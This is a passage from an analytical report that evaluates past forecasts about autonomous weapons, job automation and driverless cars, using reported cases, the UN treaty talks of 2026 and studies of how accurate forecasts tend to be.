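The Phalanx, a gun that American warships have carried since 1980, also fits the definition, because it can detect and shoot at incoming missiles by itself. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries, which are also defensive and were operating largely automatically, mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft over Iraq and killed three airmen.

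Human Rights Watch wrote that fully autonomous weapons "do not yet exist". It called the Phalanx automatic rather than autonomous, because it reacts in a set way to a narrow kind of threat. It called the Harpy a precursor because, it said, people still controlled the decision to use lethal force, which is hard to reconcile with how a Harpy attacks. Heyns was also inconsistent. He used essentially the Pentagon's definition and listed the Harpy as an "autonomous weapon system" in current use, but also wrote that nobody had yet deployed robots with full lethal autonomy.

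At the other extreme, Britain's defence ministry used to call a machine autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent", according to Watts in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*. Watts considers this standard very high and possibly unattainable. The ministry has since withdrawn the definition.

| Source of the definition | What a weapon must do | First example |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, 2012 | Select and attack targets after activation | Phalanx, 1980 |
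| Human Rights Watch, 2012 | The same, but in open and changing surroundings | None in 2012, by its own account |
| Open letter, 2015 | The same, for example a quadcopter that hunts people who fit a description | Perhaps the Kargu-2, around 2020 |
| British defence ministry, now withdrawn | Understand the purpose of its orders and decide how to act | None known |

The Pentagon's definition is too broad for scoring the warnings because it covers weapons that already existed, and a forecast that was already true when it was made deserves no credit. The open letter provides a better test, because it gives an example and excludes cruise missiles and drones whose pilots choose the targets. Under this test, a weapon counts if it searches for people or vehicles and attacks them without anyone approving the target.

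Even by this stricter test, a crude autonomous weapon was feasible before the warnings. In 2010 South Korea installed sentry guns for trials on its border with North Korea, at $200,000 each. Their heat and motion sensors can detect a person two miles away in daylight. Soldiers decide whether to fire, but Human Rights Watch cites an engineering journal's report that the gun also has an automatic mode. Nobody is supposed to be in the border strip, so the gun hardly needs to distinguish between people. The forecasts were about machines that could move and cope with less orderly places.

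### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The most famous evidence that such machines have arrived is a short passage in a UN report of March 2021. A panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya described fighting there a year earlier, in which the Tripoli government's forces drove back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones "hunted down" retreating troops and supply convoys. It named the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter with an explosive charge, as one of the lethal autonomous weapons involved, and said these weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to the operator.

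The panel described what the Kargu-2's programming allowed, but did not establish that any Kargu-2 chose a target by itself in Libya, or identify anyone whom one had killed. Its sentence about the attacks on the convoys also mentioned ordinary remotely piloted drones, which may have carried them out. Several newspapers nevertheless reported the attacks as the first time an autonomous weapon had killed someone, a claim the panel did not make. The manufacturer, STM, had advertised the drone's autonomous abilities, but its chief executive said after the report that the Kargu-2 could not attack unless an operator pressed a button.

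The report is therefore good evidence that by 2020, less than five years after the open letter, a company was selling a weapon close to the letter's example, but weak evidence that anyone had used one in that way.

### Drones that finish the attack themselves

In Ukraine, radio jamming created the demand that Heyns had foreseen. A drone that depends on its pilot is useless once the link fails, and the link often fails in the last few hundred metres, where the drone flies low and close to the enemy's jammers. Manufacturers responded by adding a small computer that takes over for the final approach. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the software tracks its shape from one video frame to the next and steers the drone into it, even if the link is lost.

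Kateryna Bondar of the US think tank CSIS reported in March 2025 that this kind of guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10 to 20 percent to 70 to 80 percent. The earlier estimate of about $1,700 per hit would then fall by more than half. If the computer adds $100 to the price of a $500 drone and 75 percent of the drones succeed, a hit costs

$600 / 0.75 = $800

These drones are not autonomous weapons by any of the definitions above, because a person selects the target. They also satisfy the Pentagon's 2012 rule for uncrewed aircraft that lose contact, which allows such aircraft to continue attacking a target a person has chosen but not to pick a new one.

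However, the step from tracking a target to finding one is small, because the two kinds of software are closely related, and some manufacturers already offer both. In October 2023 *New Scientist* reported that the Ukrainian developer of the Saker Scout drone said it had carried out small-scale attacks with no person involved. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service said that Russia was using a drone near Sumy, the V2U, that could search for and select targets by itself. The first claim comes from the drone's own developer and the second from one side in a war describing its enemy's equipment. Neither report identifies an attack that outsiders could check.

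Reports from late 2026 are similar. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say that armed drones able to strike independently are already in use in a few places but have not been widely rolled out. These activists want a treaty, so they have good reason to point to wider use if they know of any. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) says that weapons with minimal human oversight "may become common on battlefields".

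The British ministry's forecast of fully autonomous swarms by 2025 came fairly close. In September 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Ukrainian units had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times. The software lets a few drones, typically three, coordinate when each one strikes. But the swarms are not fully autonomous, because soldiers choose the target and authorise the attack.

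### When people approve what a computer proposes

The largest military use of AI so far is choosing targets for people to approve. Maven, a Pentagon system supplied by the software company Palantir, uses satellite images, drone video and other intelligence to suggest targets. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that Maven had helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, which began on February 28. One strike in that war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, while Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings on the strike.

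Maven is not an autonomous weapon, because a person decides on each strike and other weapons carry it out. But formal approval may mean little at a thousand targets a day, which is one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't measure how long anyone spent on a target, because many officers can review targets at once and planners had probably prepared a good part of the list before the war. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that officers in Gaza had often spent about 20 seconds on each person a system called Lavender had marked as a suspected militant. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said analysts checked every target.

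Human Rights Watch anticipated this problem in 2012. Its definition of fully autonomous weapons included those supervised by a human whose oversight is too limited to make a difference. It also described "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine despite evidence that it is wrong. Its example was the C-RAM, a gun that shoots down rockets and mortar shells, whose operators have half a second to overrule it. Maven and Lavender don't fire anything, so they fall outside the organisation's definition, but its warning about limited human oversight describes the wars of 2023 to 2026 better than its warnings about robots do.

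### Spread, assassination and mass killing

The technology has spread among states. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (2021) lists ten examples, including a small Australian flying munition and a Chinese uncrewed boat, though it presents them as cases of growing autonomy, not finished autonomous weapons. Turkey, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States also have programmes. Many more countries have older systems, and Scharre counts about 30 with defensive weapons that can fire by themselves under supervision.

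Islamic State dropped grenades from commercial quadcopters in 2016 and 2017, and many armed groups have copied the method, but a person flew the drone each time. There is no confirmed case of a terrorist or criminal group using a weapon that finds its own targets.

In November 2020, Israel killed the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in Iran with a machine gun mounted on a parked pickup truck. This was the closest thing to the assassination that the signatories feared. The *New York Times* later reported that software corrected the aim for the truck's shaking and for a 1.6-second delay in relaying video and commands. A sniper in another country identified Fakhrizadeh on the screen and fired. Remote control is enough for an assassin who knows exactly whom to kill, and letting a machine choose the target only adds the risk of killing the wrong person.

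There is also no known case of autonomous weapons selecting members of an ethnic group to kill. Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, told ABC News in November 2026 that "these weapons enable atrocities", but the report includes no example.

| Claim | By the Pentagon's definition | Only weapons that search for people or vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | Since 1980 | By the early 2020s, for easily recognised targets |
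| Used in war | By 2003 | A few reports since 2020, none confirmed |
| Spread | About 30 countries | Several states, no confirmed armed group |
| Assassination or mass killing | No known case | No known case |

There is a good case that the warnings were right and came early enough to be useful. The signatories of 2015 expected such weapons within "years", and weapons much like their example were on sale within five. The experts whom Human Rights Watch quoted were too cautious, since the earlier of their two dates, 2032, is still six years away. Heyns correctly predicted that the loss of radio links would be a motive for autonomy and that it would start with narrow tasks. Cheap mass production has also arrived, and the factories could add target-finding software to millions of drones.

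However, the weapon that became the Kalashnikov of the 2020s is the remotely piloted drone, which the letter's signatories explicitly left out, so the millions of these drones do not count towards the forecast. CEPA's *Between Killer Robots and Flawless AI* found that people were still in or on the decision-making loop, and it found no evidence that any army had used "self-learning" fully autonomous weapons in battle. The letter covered a broader category of weapons, but no attack by those has been confirmed either. Armies may be hiding such attacks. A drone that has lost its link leaves little evidence of whether a person or software chose the target, and neither side in Ukraine has much reason to publish that evidence.

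The forecast that autonomous weapons would be feasible was right. The forecasts about how they would be used and spread have been neither confirmed nor refuted, and nor has the forecast that machines could never be good enough to be lawful. Heyns was more careful on this last point than Human Rights Watch. He thought a machine might meet the legal standard on a traditional battlefield if it only returned fire, but not where it had to tell a fighter in plain clothes from a civilian holding a large piece of metal. AI systems can now describe a scene like the one with the toy guns, but nobody has shown that a weapon could do so reliably in a war.

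### The treaty talks

Campaigners aimed for a treaty that would ban the weapons before any army had them. They argued that this was achievable because states had banned blinding lasers before anyone used them in war. Talks started quickly. States first debated autonomous weapons on May 30, 2013, according to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* reports that in November 2013, 117 states agreed to hold a meeting of experts in May 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that contains the ban on blinding lasers.

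Twelve years of meetings followed without a ban. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, and the convention's review conference in Geneva that November was the last realistic chance to start negotiating one. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was scaled back. Løvold works for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but the account is unusually detailed.

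Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had bracketed all its operative parts as disputed. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions", but the instrument no longer had to be binding. Russia reportedly objected to all three words. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition.

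The sceptics were therefore right that no ban would come soon, but partly for a reason they had not given. Anderson and Waxman had expected trouble over where to draw the line, and competing definitions did cause some. The deciding factor in Geneva was that the convention works by consensus, so one country can block the rest. Ackerman's claim that a ban would not work is untested, because there has never been one.

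Human Rights Watch (2013) warned more specifically that without global rules, the United States might abandon its own policy once other countries began developing the weapons. So far it has not. The Pentagon issued a new directive in January 2023, and Human Rights Watch (2023) found that it kept the old definition almost word for word, but thought it had similar shortcomings. Even the 2012 version allowed officials to approve any autonomous weapon that passed a review, and to waive most of that review in an emergency, so the policy was never a ban.

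The states in Geneva gave themselves until 2028 to work out a possible agreement, which any of the convention's 128 members can block.

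## Which methods and sources erred, and in which direction

Most of the famous forecasts that can now be scored were too early or too high, but the pattern is much stronger for driverless cars than for jobs or weapons. The table lists them by field, with some older and later forecasts for comparison. "Open" means the forecast's period has not ended, and "no verdict" means it has ended but the data can't show whether the forecast was right. A plus sign means the delay is still growing.

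| Made | Forecast or target | Source | Method | Due | Outcome | Error and delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Bureau of Labor Statistics: 10.1% more US jobs | Official | Trend projection | 2018 | 6.6% more | Too high |
| 2013 | Bureau of Labor Statistics: 10.8% more | Official | Trend projection | 2022 | 13.2% more | Too low |
| 2015 | Bureau of Labor Statistics: 6.5% more | Official | Trend projection | 2024 | 12.9% more | Too low |
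| 2013 | Frey and Osborne: machines could do 47% of US jobs | Academics | Expert labels and classifier | 2023–33 | Unclear so far | Open |
| 2014 | Pew: 48% of respondents expect a net loss of jobs | Mixed experts | Expert survey | 2025 | No usable data | No verdict |
| 2014 | Gartner: a third of jobs gone | Consultancy | Not published | 2025 | US jobs grew | Far too high |
| 2016 | World Economic Forum: net loss of 5.1 million jobs | Business group | Employer survey | 2020 | Pandemic hid any effect | No verdict |
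| 2016 | Hinton: software better than radiologists | Academic | Recent progress | 2021 | Narrow tasks only | Too early, about 5 years |
| 2012 | Brin: public can ride in driverless cars | Company | Announced date | 2017 | Phoenix suburbs, 2020 | Too early, 3 years |
| 2012 | IEEE: up to 75% of cars autonomous | Engineers | Judgement | 2040 | – | Open |
| 2013 | Nissan: self-driving models on sale | Company | Announced date | 2020 | None | Too early, 6 years+ |
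| 2013 | Morgan Stanley: complete self-driving capability | Analysts | Market model | 2022 | Small areas only | Too early, 4 years+ |
| 2013 | Litman: 30–50% of travel | Planner | Past adoption rates | 2040s | – | Open |
| 2014 | IHS: 230,000 sales a year | Analysts | Market model | 2025 | A few thousand taxis | Too high, 1 year+ |
| 2014 | Kalanick: transition takes decades | Company | Judgement | 2035 | – | Open |
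| 2014 | Barra: hands-free Cadillac | Company | Announced date | 2016 | 2017 | Too early, 1 year |
| 2015 | Foxx: driverless cars around the world | Official | Judgement | 2025 | Several countries | About right |
| 2015 | Musk: full autonomy | Company | Announced date | 2018 | None | Too early, 8 years+ |
| 2015 | Musk: complete autonomy | Company | Announced date | 2017 | None | Too early, 9 years+ |
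| 2015 | Baidu: driverless vehicles on the road | Company | Announced date | 2018 | Taxis in 2022 | Too early, 4 years |
| 2016 | Shladover: cars that drive anywhere | Academic | Judgement | 2075 | – | Open |
| 2016 | Ford: driverless ride-hailing car | Company | Announced date | 2021 | None | Too early, 5 years+ |
| 2016 | Zimmer: most Lyft rides autonomous | Company | Announced date | 2021 | Far below half | Too early, 5 years+ |
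| 2018 | Brooks: no ten-city taxi service before this date | Sceptic | Judgement | 2025 | 2026 | Right |
| 2018 | Brooks: no pick-up anywhere in a major city before this date | Sceptic | Judgement | 2032 | 2024 | Too late, 8 years |
| 2000 | Congress: a third of strike aircraft uncrewed | Legislature | Target | 2010 | None | Missed, 16 years+ |
| 2000 | Congress: a third of ground combat vehicles uncrewed | Legislature | Target | 2015 | None | Missed, 11 years+ |
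| 2000 | Condit and Kresa: both goals technically achievable | Companies | Judgement | 2010, 2015 | Jet landed on carrier in 2013, no robot tanks | Too early, 3 and 11 years+ |
| 2000 | Hoeper: uncrewed ground vehicles ready | Official | Judgement | 2015 | No large ones fielded | Too early, 11 years+ |
| 2002 | National Research Council: field robots still need more than one soldier each | Academic committee | Technical review | 2025 | Up to two per robot | Right |
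| 2011 | Pentagon: Apache crews steer drones | Official | Target | 2012 | About 2013 | Missed by a year |
| 2011 | Pentagon: uncrewed wingman | Official | Target | About 2025 | Prototypes flew | Partly met |
| 2011 | British defence ministry: autonomous swarms | Official | Judgement | 2025 | Small swarms, people choose targets | Slightly too early |
| 2012 | Human Rights Watch: fully autonomous weapons | Campaigners | Quoted experts | 2032–42 | Feasible by early 2020s | Too late, about 10 years |
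| 2013 | Pentagon: drones in civilian airspace | Official | Target | 2015 | Limited rules in 2016 | Missed |
| 2015 | Open letter: autonomous weapons feasible within years | Campaigners | Recent progress | 2035 at the latest | Similar weapon on sale by 2020 | Right |
| 2016 | Russia: 30% of combat power robotic | Official | Target | 2025 | Few robot vehicles, millions of drones | Depends on the measure |

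Some well-known statements, such as the White House's estimate of driving jobs at risk and Mabus's forecast about the F-35, are missing because they set no deadline.

Excluding the targets, the table contains 24 forecasts with a verdict. Sixteen were too early or too high, four were about right, and four were too late or too low. If the 20 errors were independent and equally likely to fall in either direction, 16 or more would be too early or too high about once in 170 tries.

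The 24 forecasts are far from independent. Thirteen concern driverless cars, where most forecasters were watching the same few prototypes, and two of those thirteen come from Musk. Outside the car industry, six forecasts were too early or too high and three were too late or too low. If errors in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven toward early or high forecasts would occur by chance about one time in four. All 24 were included because they were prominent or help to explain a forecast that was.

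### How the methods did

Announced launch dates have the worst record. All eight in the table were for cars, and all were too early. The typical company gave itself about four years and has needed at least twice as long.

Companies also postponed their target dates by more years than had passed since they set them. Quartz reports that by the time Lyft went public in 2019, it had moved Zimmer's date for mostly autonomous rides from 2021 to 2029, a delay of eight years in less than three. Nissan's date was 2020, but in 2016 its chief executive, Carlos Ghosn, gave "probably 2025" for a car with no driver.

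The two market models, from Morgan Stanley and IHS, did little better. Such models calculate yearly sales from assumptions about launch dates, prices and buyers, so an error in the launch date affects all the later figures. More recent analysts have been far more cautious. In 2025 Goldman Sachs expected about 35,000 robotaxis in the United States in 2030, according to Fortune (2026). IHS had expected more than six times that many sales in 2025 alone, although the two forecasts cover different kinds of car. Goldman Sachs may have been too cautious, since it started from a count of 1,500 robotaxis in 2025 and Waymo alone had about 3,000 by the end of that year.

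Forecasts based on recent successes had mixed results. Hinton was too early when he reasoned from the progress of neural networks on images, but the signatories of the 2015 letter, who reasoned from progress in AI, were right that autonomous weapons were close. Their forecast was easier to get right because it concerned only feasibility, whereas Hinton's advice also depended on the demand for doctors. Demonstrations can also mislead, because the company chooses what people see. In 2016 Tesla released a video of a car that seemed to drive itself. According to the think tank AEI, a former Tesla engineer has since testified to helping stage it.

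The surveys of experts and employers were neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. Pew's respondents split almost evenly, and the change that the World Economic Forum forecast was too small to detect. Like the surveys, Frey and Osborne's method relied on experts' judgements. A classifier can extend those judgements to hundreds of occupations but can't correct a mistake that all the experts made. The Oxford group underrated how hard accounting would be to automate, and the theory behind their choice of skills overstated how much creative work would protect writers.

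Trend projection erred in both directions, as did forecasters' unaided judgement. The Bureau of Labor Statistics overestimated US job growth for 2008 to 2018, then underestimated it twice. Its *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2012 to 2022 also compared its projections for individual occupations with a naive model in which every occupation keeps its existing share of employment. The gaps between projected and actual shares, added up over all occupations, came to 17.1 points for the Bureau and 17.8 for the naive model. In the evaluation for 2014 to 2024, the totals were 19.6 and 21.1.

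The Bureau reduced the error by only 4 percent in the first period and 7 percent in the second. It did better at projecting whether groups of occupations would grow or shrink, and was right 77 percent of the time in the first period and 86 percent in the second. These are modest successes, but no other method in the table has been tested against a simple alternative for as long.

### Whether money or method explains the errors

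The next table sorts the 24 forecasts by source. The committee of the National Research Council counts as academic.

| Source | Too early or too high | About right | Too late or too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with something to sell | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Consultancies and analysts | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Officials | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Academics | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Campaigners | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Outside sceptics | 0 | 1 | 1 |

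The table alone can't show whether commercial interest caused the errors. Nearly all the company forecasts were launch dates for cars, so the effect of the source can't be separated from that of the method or the technology. Comparing forecasters within one field helps a little.

Musk and Kalanick both ran companies with much at stake in driverless cars, and neither published a method. In 2014 Kalanick expected the transition to take decades, while a year and a half later Musk expected complete autonomy in two years. A commercial interest can evidently favor an early or a late date, depending on what the company sells. An early date made Tesla's cars more attractive to buyers, whereas Uber relied on human drivers in 2014 and had reason to reassure them.

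Kalanick's own forecasts changed along with Uber's interests. Mobility Lab's *Uber's plan for self-driving cars bigger than its taxi disruption* (2015) reports that by August 2015, after Uber had hired its robotics researchers, Kalanick had indicated that customers could expect a driverless fleet by 2030. The World Economic Forum's *Uber CEO Travis Kalanick* (2016) reports that the following June, he thought the spread of self-driving vehicles within a decade could end car ownership. This is some of the best evidence here that incentives matter, because the forecaster and the technology are the same throughout, but it isn't conclusive, since Kalanick had also learned more from the new staff and prototypes had improved.

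Neither Frey and Osborne nor the Bureau of Labor Statistics had a product to sell, so their errors differed mainly because of their questions and methods. Both published estimates in 2013 that covered nearly all US occupations. Frey and Osborne asked what machines could do, while the Bureau asked how many people employers would need. Frey and Osborne's approach was better at identifying occupations that would collapse, such as telemarketing, for which the Bureau had projected only a small decline from 2008 to 2018. But it also wrongly flagged many occupations, including accountants.

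The military forecasts of 2000 to 2002 are harder to interpret. Condit and Kresa, who ran companies that hoped to build uncrewed weapons, were too optimistic about the same ground robots that the National Research Council's committee doubted. But the committee had less to gain and had also used a better method, going through the technical requirements one by one, so either could explain the difference.

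Campaigners did not predict dates that were too early, although they had a reason to make the danger seem close. Human Rights Watch chose a forecast of 20 to 30 years, which was too long, and the signatories of the open letter were right about feasibility. The wish to alarm people may still have influenced the letter's untested forecasts about terrorists and mass killing.

Officials' forecasts look fairly balanced in the table, but much of that balance comes from the Bureau's projections and from Foxx. *Where's My Self-Driving Car?* (2021) says Foxx also forecast in 2016 that fully autonomous cars would be everywhere by 2021. If so, he made that bad forecast within about a year of his good one.

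Sceptics who were not selling driverless cars avoided the industry's excessive optimism but were sometimes too pessimistic, as Brooks was about taxis that pick people up anywhere. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) nevertheless rates his predictions about cars, AI and spaceflight as "a little too optimistic" overall. However, he is judging his own forecasts. He uses a separate category, "hemming and hawing", for apparent achievements that rely on people whose role companies did not disclose, and another judge might count some of those as failures of his forecasts.

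Expertise did not guarantee accuracy either. Hinton knew neural networks as well as anyone and was still wrong about the timing. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found that general technical expertise helped American forecasters only slightly, if at all, and that expertise in the particular field made no difference. Fewer than half of their predictions had come true or were coming true. Their predictions about a technology's effects were less accurate than those about the technology itself, and the same was true of the forecasts about radiologists and truck drivers.

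### What larger studies found

A larger sample can show whether the famous forecasts are typical. The best-known such study, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), tested whether nine attributes of a forecast affected its accuracy. Only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, and experts were best at predicting whether it would happen. Predicted dates were too early as often as they were too late.

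Mullins, who had also worked on the first study, then looked only at forecasts with horizons of ten years or more in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). Mullins's team managed to check 435 forecasts from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000. They counted a forecast as successful if the named date was off by no more than 30 percent of the horizon. By that rule, a forecast made in 2013 for 2020 would succeed if the event came between about 2018 and 2022.

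By this rule, forecasts from quantitative trend analysis succeeded 48 percent of the time, those from formal models 38 percent, and those from expert opinion 16 percent. The expert figure mostly reflects a single 1964 RAND study, which supplied 60 of the 61 forecasts. Economic forecasts had the lowest success rate of any subject, at 18 percent, which is a reason for caution about predictions of job totals.

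Mullins again found no tendency to be too early or too late. Unlike in the first study, the horizon made no difference, though all the horizons were long. Among the famous forecasts, those with longer horizons did better. Foxx allowed ten years for driverless cars and was about right, while companies that allowed two to seven years were wrong. This doesn't mean that distant events are easier to predict, because setting a short horizon for a technology with unsolved problems is itself optimistic.

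Military forecasts seem to do much better. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 forecasts for about 2020 from works that five authors wrote in the 1990s, including a thriller. Ten senior US Army scientists scored each forecast from 0 (false) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. Kott and Perconti's 2025 update for the NATO Defense College, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, put accuracy at 76 percent or better, depending on the definition.

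Kott and Perconti scored forecasts generously, counting one as entirely true if anyone in the world had a tested working system, offered one for sale or used one experimentally. They also removed caveats from the forecasts, so "X may be possible if research succeeds" became "X will be available". This could make a cautious forecaster look either better or worse. They did not count technologies that arrived but that no one on their list had predicted.

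Forecasts about information technology were more accurate than forecasts about physical technology. Those about sensors, command systems, and cyber and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. Driverless cars and robot tanks need both kinds of technology, but the lower figure is more relevant because they have to move safely through the physical world. However, Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than forecasts about other technologies in their sample, and they could not explain why.

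Forecasts about information technology were also the more accurate ones in a much older list. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published 100 innovations that they thought "very likely" by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports a review at Bell Labs in which eight specialists rated them. About 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, but no more than half were right in any other field. The widespread use of computers in business was among the best forecasts, and human hibernation was among the worst. Albright suggested that computing was easier to forecast because its costs were already falling steadily in 1967.

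The list is also a good example of overconfidence. About 45 of the 100 forecasts came true, but Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of them. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, considers other readings of that remark but concludes that they were probably hugely overconfident. If they gave every forecast a probability of 0.9, their Brier score was

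0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45

Saying 0.5 each time would have scored 0.25, which is much better.

The studies' success rates range from 14 to 76 percent, and the scoring rules differ so much that one can't rank the forecasters by them:

| Study | What counted as success | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues, 11 years or more ahead | Event within 30% of the horizon around the date | 14% |
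| Fye and colleagues, up to 10 years ahead | The same | 38–39% |
| Mullins, 10 years or more ahead | The same, or within the stated range | 35% |
| Albright | Specialists judged that it had happened by 2000 | About 45% |
| Kott and Perconti | A tested working system somewhere in the world | 76% |

Muehlhauser later looked for lessons in such studies and found few. In Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, he lists the obstacles: vague wording, no stated confidence, weak incentives to be accurate and usually no simple forecast for comparison. He was not convinced that the random guesses Fye and Mullins used were a good baseline. The findings about method are therefore tentative, but they agree with the job forecasts, where trend projection had the better record.

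### Why the famous forecasts came out too early

The way researchers measure errors partly explains why forecasts in general appear to err in both directions, while the famous ones lean heavily towards too early. Mullins could measure an error in timing only for events that had happened, which was true of 236 out of 423 forecasts. The calculation left out the rest, including any event that was overdue. It also left out 12 outliers that had missed by more than 23 years.

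Applying the same rule to the eleven car forecasts from 2012 to 2016 that have a verdict makes them look far better. The rule counts only the four whose predicted events have since happened, and these were 0, 1, 3 and 4 years late, an average of two years. The other seven are already more than five years late on average. Some of Mullins's missing cases may be quantities that moved in the opposite direction from the forecast, but the finding that errors balance out is weaker than it appears.

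People also judged the famous forecasts on deployment when the technology had got only as far as feasibility. Kott and Perconti's rule makes it possible to see how much this matters. Six of the eleven car forecasts described something that at least one company could do by the due date, if only in tests. Two more, by Zimmer and Morgan Stanley, were feasible only in small areas and might earn half a mark. The average is then

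(6 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0) / 11 ≈ 0.64

This is almost the same as the 0.65 for physical military technologies. The close match is partly luck, since the half marks are a matter of judgement. But only one of the eleven forecasts, Foxx's, was clearly right about deployment. The companies' engineers may have been about as good as other forecasters at judging feasibility, and the large errors came from assuming that regular service would soon follow.

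The military record shows the same gap between machines that exist and machines in service. Most of the Army scientists who rated the forecast that a tank, gun or mortar would operate without a crew called it entirely true, although the US Army had no robot tanks in service. Kott (2019), in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, argues that planners in the 1990s should have predicted that the technology for Future Combat Systems was decades away. That is easier to say in hindsight. A list of machines that will exist somewhere by 2020 does little to help planners decide when an army can rely on them.

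Fame can produce a bias even when forecasters have none. Suppose that ten people forecast the same event, that their dates scatter around the true one with a standard deviation of five years, and that they are right on average. If newspapers repeat only the earliest date, the famous forecast will be too early by about

1.54 × 5 ≈ 7.7 years

where 1.54 is how far, in standard deviations, the lowest of ten random values typically falls below the average. Something like this happened with jobs, where the boldest version of a claim, such as Gartner's one job in three or the popular reading of Frey and Osborne, was the one that spread.

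Newspapers' choice of whom to quote explains less of the error in forecasts about cars, because optimism was common throughout the industry. Lesser-known companies also named early dates. In August 2016, the start-up NuTonomy was planning self-driving taxis in ten cities by 2020, and the suppliers Delphi and Mobileye promised a Level 4 system for 2019, but neither happened.

Confusing targets with forecasts affects the overall result even less. Two-thirds of the forecasts in the table were too early or too high, and adding the six targets, with the four clearly missed ones counted as errors of the same kind, leaves that share at two-thirds. Removing Congress's one-third goals, which became famous as failed predictions, makes only the military record look better.

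Ignoring demand is a good explanation for why some forecasts overestimated job losses, such as those among radiologists and truck drivers. It does not explain why driverless cars arrived later than forecast, because Waymo had plenty of willing passengers. Ignoring demand can also make a forecast too low. Ukraine's shortage of artillery shells created a demand for cheap drones, which the Pentagon's planners had not expected.

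### What came too late or too low

The forecasts most clearly underestimated software. Frey and Osborne underestimated its ability to write and program, Autor its ability to use judgement and common sense, and Levy and Murnane its ability to drive. They all assumed that programmers would have to write human knowledge as explicit rules, but machines learned it from examples instead.

Forecasters also underestimated how quickly a technology can spread once it works. Ukraine made more than twice as many drones in 2024 as Zelensky had promised. Brooks says he failed to foresee the growth in launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times eight years later. Companies expected the first reliable service too soon, whereas sceptics were more likely to underestimate the growth that followed it.

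Any list of old forecasts probably undercounts failures to foresee a technology, because it contains only what somebody predicted. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation of their study and think that such failures are just as serious as predicting a technology that never arrives. In 2018 Brooks predicted that a big new idea in AI would emerge no earlier than 2023, which was a good guess, but he did not foresee that it would be language models. No prominent military forecast from 2010 to 2016 included cheap, remotely piloted drones causing most of the losses in a major war, so the table has no row for this development.
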